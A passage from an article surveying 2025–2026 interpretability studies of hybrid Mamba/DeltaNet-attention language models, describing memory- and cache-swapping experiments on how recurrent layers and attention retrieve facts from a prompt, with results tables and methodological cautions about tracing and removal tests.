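| Bob's location | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garden |
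| Carol's location | Hall | Hall | Hall |
| Question | Where is Alice's ball? | Where is Carol's cup? | Where is Carol's cup? |
| Correct answer | Garden | Hall | Hall |

(The real questions name only the object.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the test prompt up to its last token.
2. In every recurrent layer after the last attention layer, replace the memory with the one from the control prompt. Process the last token and record the scores.
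3. Repeat step 2 with the exchanged memory.
4. Subtract the control scores from the exchanged scores.

The stream entering these layers still comes from the test prompt, so the query is still about Alice's location. If the layers look up that location, the score for "kitchen" should rise relative to "garden". If they only copy the answer to the memory prompt's own question, the score for "hall" should rise.

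The exchange raised the probability of "kitchen" relative to both "garden" and "hall" in four models. The table shows how much it multiplied the probability of "kitchen" relative to "garden", as a geometric mean over 200 generated stories. The third column gives the share of stories in which the probability of "kitchen" rose relative to both alternatives.

| Model | Change in odds | Stories with both gains | Extra first-place answers without the last attention update |
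|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | × 2.7 | 100% | 22 points |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | × 1.7 | 99% | 11 points |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | × 1.5 | 99% | 4.4 points |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | × 1.3 | 91% | 1.4 points |

These shifts rarely changed the model's top answer, because the last attention layer had already put "garden" well ahead. If "garden" starts with a probability of 0.90 and "kitchen" with 0.01, multiplying the odds by 2.7 changes these probabilities only to about 0.88 and 0.03. For the last column, the researchers left out the last attention layer's update to the final token. Without it, the location from the exchanged memory became the top answer more often.

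The result held in each model on 200 new stories that presented the facts as a paragraph. The factor was 3.0 in Nemotron-H-8B and 1.6 in Granite-4.0-H-Small, but only 1.1 in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, where the effect is real but very small.

### Controls and models without the effect

The exchange might have raised the odds of "kitchen" because any change to the memory disturbs the output. To check this, Kale and colleagues exchanged two locations that the question didn't ask about. In Nemotron-H-8B, this changed the odds by a factor of only 1.06.

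The layers might also store each location by its row in the list instead of by name. In the original exchange, the new location appears in the same row as Alice's old one, so either kind of lookup would give "kitchen". In another test, the researchers moved the facts to different rows, so that Alice's location differed from the one now in her old row. The location tied to Alice gained more in 98 per cent of stories in both models tested, Nemotron-H-8B and Granite-4.0-H-Small.

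Three other models showed no effect. One was RecurrentGemma-9B, whose memory is a vector updated entry by entry, with no addresses for a query to match. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, have the same kind of memory as the four successful models, and both answered the unmodified questions well. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which does show the effect, by pruning and distilling the 12B model. So the architecture permits this kind of retrieval but doesn't determine whether a model uses it.

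The effect also depends on the type of answer. In Nemotron-H-8B, it was almost absent for room numbers, even when each number was a single token. Writing the numbers as words barely strengthened it. Kale and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The second route seems to matter little for ordinary accuracy. Replacing the outputs of the five late Mamba layers with averages lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy from 69.8 to 67.3 per cent. Setting them to zero lowered it by 19 points, which is another reason to choose the replacement carefully in removal experiments. The swap shows that these layers can look up a fact, but not that the model usually needs them to.

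This route may also depend on attention indirectly. The late Mamba layers fill their memories from streams that have already passed through every attention layer, and attention helps compute the key that they look up. Switching off all attention would remove both contributions, so the model could fail completely, as in Michalak and Abreu's experiments, even if its recurrent layers normally retrieved some facts.

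### Swapping whole caches before the question

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) worked with all the layers at once, mainly in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. Qwen3.5 places an attention layer after every three recurrent layers. The recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size memory like Mamba's. Falcon-H1 runs Mamba and attention side by side in every layer.

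The researchers ran a model on a context, such as a small dictionary or an instruction to answer only in French. They then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent memory, cleared the other and let the model process a question. The results for Qwen3.5-4B were as follows:

| Task | Both kept | Attention cache only | Recurrent memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in a dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% |
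| Find an item by its place in a list | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Answer in the requested language | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Adopt a described persona | 69% | 14% | 49% |

Falcon-H1-3B showed the same pattern. In two larger Falcon models, however, the attention cache preserved the persona slightly better than the recurrent memory did.

Clearing one store creates a combination that never occurs in normal use, which could explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent memory from another. The two contexts had different dictionaries and specified different answer languages. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer had the value from the context that supplied the attention cache and the language from the context that supplied the recurrent memory. The language result was weaker in Falcon-H1-34B, where about 72 per cent of answers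 had both the expected value and the expected language.

The recurrent memory still held some information about the words in the context. With only this memory, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly reported 87 per cent of the time that "sleep" had appeared in a list of related words such as "bed" and "pillow", compared with 10 per cent for unrelated words. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the memory preserves the general meaning of a list but can't be used to look up specific items.

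These experiments barely overlap with those of Kale and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict that conclusion. The last layer of Qwen3.5-4B is an attention layer, and Falcon-H1 has attention in every layer, so neither model has the late recurrent layers that Kale and colleagues tested. Afendulev and colleagues also scored only the words the models produced, so they would miss a change in odds that didn't change the top answer. Measuring how the mixed caches changed the score of the other dictionary's value would be a more sensitive test.

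### Preparing the query for attention

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how recurrent layers help attention find the right entry in the prompt. They gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. They then copied the last-token output of a block of recurrent layers between two prompts that had the same dictionary but different questions. A block is all the consecutive recurrent layers between two attention layers.

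In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the output of layers 16 to 18 made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99 per cent of pairs, and layer 19, the next attention layer, shifted its attention to the other entry. Copying any other block's output never changed the answer in this way. Zeng and colleagues also recomputed the attention weights with either the query or the dictionary entries taken from a run without layers 16 to 18. Only replacing the query greatly weakened the preference for the correct entry, so the block mainly prepares the query that attention uses to find the entry.

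Copying the block's memory alone produced the same change. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-to-last token, copied the memories of the three layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving model process its own last token. This again redirected 99 per cent of answers.

Afendulev and colleagues also swapped recurrent memory in a Qwen3.5 model, but the retrieved value didn't change. The results differ because they made the swap before the model processed the question, when the memory contained a different dictionary but no question. Zeng and colleagues made it afterwards, between prompts with identical dictionaries, so the memories differed only in the question. Together, the results suggest that attention in Qwen3.5 finds the value, while the recurrent memory helps specify which value to find.

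Kale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the layers before the last attention layer. In all three studies, then, attention does most of the retrieval. Two of them also show that recurrent layers prepare the query. Afendulev and colleagues' swap did not test this, because the model processed the question normally after the swap. Only Kale and colleagues found that some recurrent layers also retrieve facts.

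Zeng and colleagues also moved this preparation between architectures. They replaced the two relevant blocks in Granite 4.0-7B with the one from Qwen3.5-9B, using trained linear maps to convert between the models' vectors. Accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with zero when they removed Granite's blocks without replacing them. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet can apparently perform the same preparation here, although the reverse replacement worked much less well.

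### What a sweep copied from GPT would miss

A GPT-style trace restores residual vectors, attention outputs and MLP outputs, so in a mixed model it leaves out the outputs and memories of the recurrent layers. Restoring the residual stream at an earlier token can still affect these memories indirectly, because later recurrent layers then write something different to memory for that token. If the stream is restored after the last attention layer, any resulting change at the end of the prompt must have come through a recurrent layer or its convolution, so a full sweep could detect this route. But each restoration would restore only one token's contribution to a memory that combines many, and its effect would be measured on a probability that attention may already have pushed close to 1.

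Going through the recurrent layers one by one can fail too. Zeng and colleagues compared single layers with the whole block before the relevant attention layer:

| Model | Accuracy with the block removed | Answers redirected by copying the block | Answers redirected by the best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 13% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Granite 4.0-1B | 0% | 100% | 93% |

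In the Qwen models, a layer-by-layer sweep would find nothing, although the three layers together control the answer. Meng and colleagues had a similar problem in GPT and used windows of ten layers. A ten-layer window in Qwen3.5 would include attention layers, so it couldn't separate their effect from the recurrent layers' effect. The blocks between attention layers are a more natural unit, but a single block can be too small. Granite 4.0-7B needed two blocks copied together, and Qwen3.5-27B needed five.

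The second row also shows that a removal test can mislead. Qwen3.5-9B answered every question correctly without the block because later attention layers made up for the loss. Removal can also single out layers that the model needs for every answer but that don't determine which answer it gives. Removing the first recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B lowered accuracy to 5 per cent, yet copying the output of the first block between questions had no effect. Replacing that block with a simple linear map applied to each token brought accuracy back to 100 per cent. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, likewise found that removing the first block did the most damage to recall in mixed models they had trained themselves, though the blocks in those models contained attention as well as Mamba.

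Software can also hide the recurrent memory's effect. Afendulev and colleagues warn that most public implementations use a restored recurrent memory only when they process one token at a time. If the experimenter supplies the whole question at once, the code silently ignores the restored memory and starts from zero. The experiment then appears to show that the memory contains nothing useful. In one model, restoring the memory changed no output score until the researchers supplied the question token by token. Control runs can still look normal, because the attention cache alone may produce the right answer. Before trusting any result, the researchers therefore check that replacing the restored memory with zeros changes the output.

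In all these retrieval tasks, the prompt contains the needed fact, whereas completing "The Space Needle is in" requires the model to recall "Seattle" from its weights. The studies therefore can't show whether a mixed model has GPT's early site, or whether recurrent layers or attention carry a recalled fact to the end of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues' trace of pure Mamba doesn't answer this either, because that model has no attention layers.
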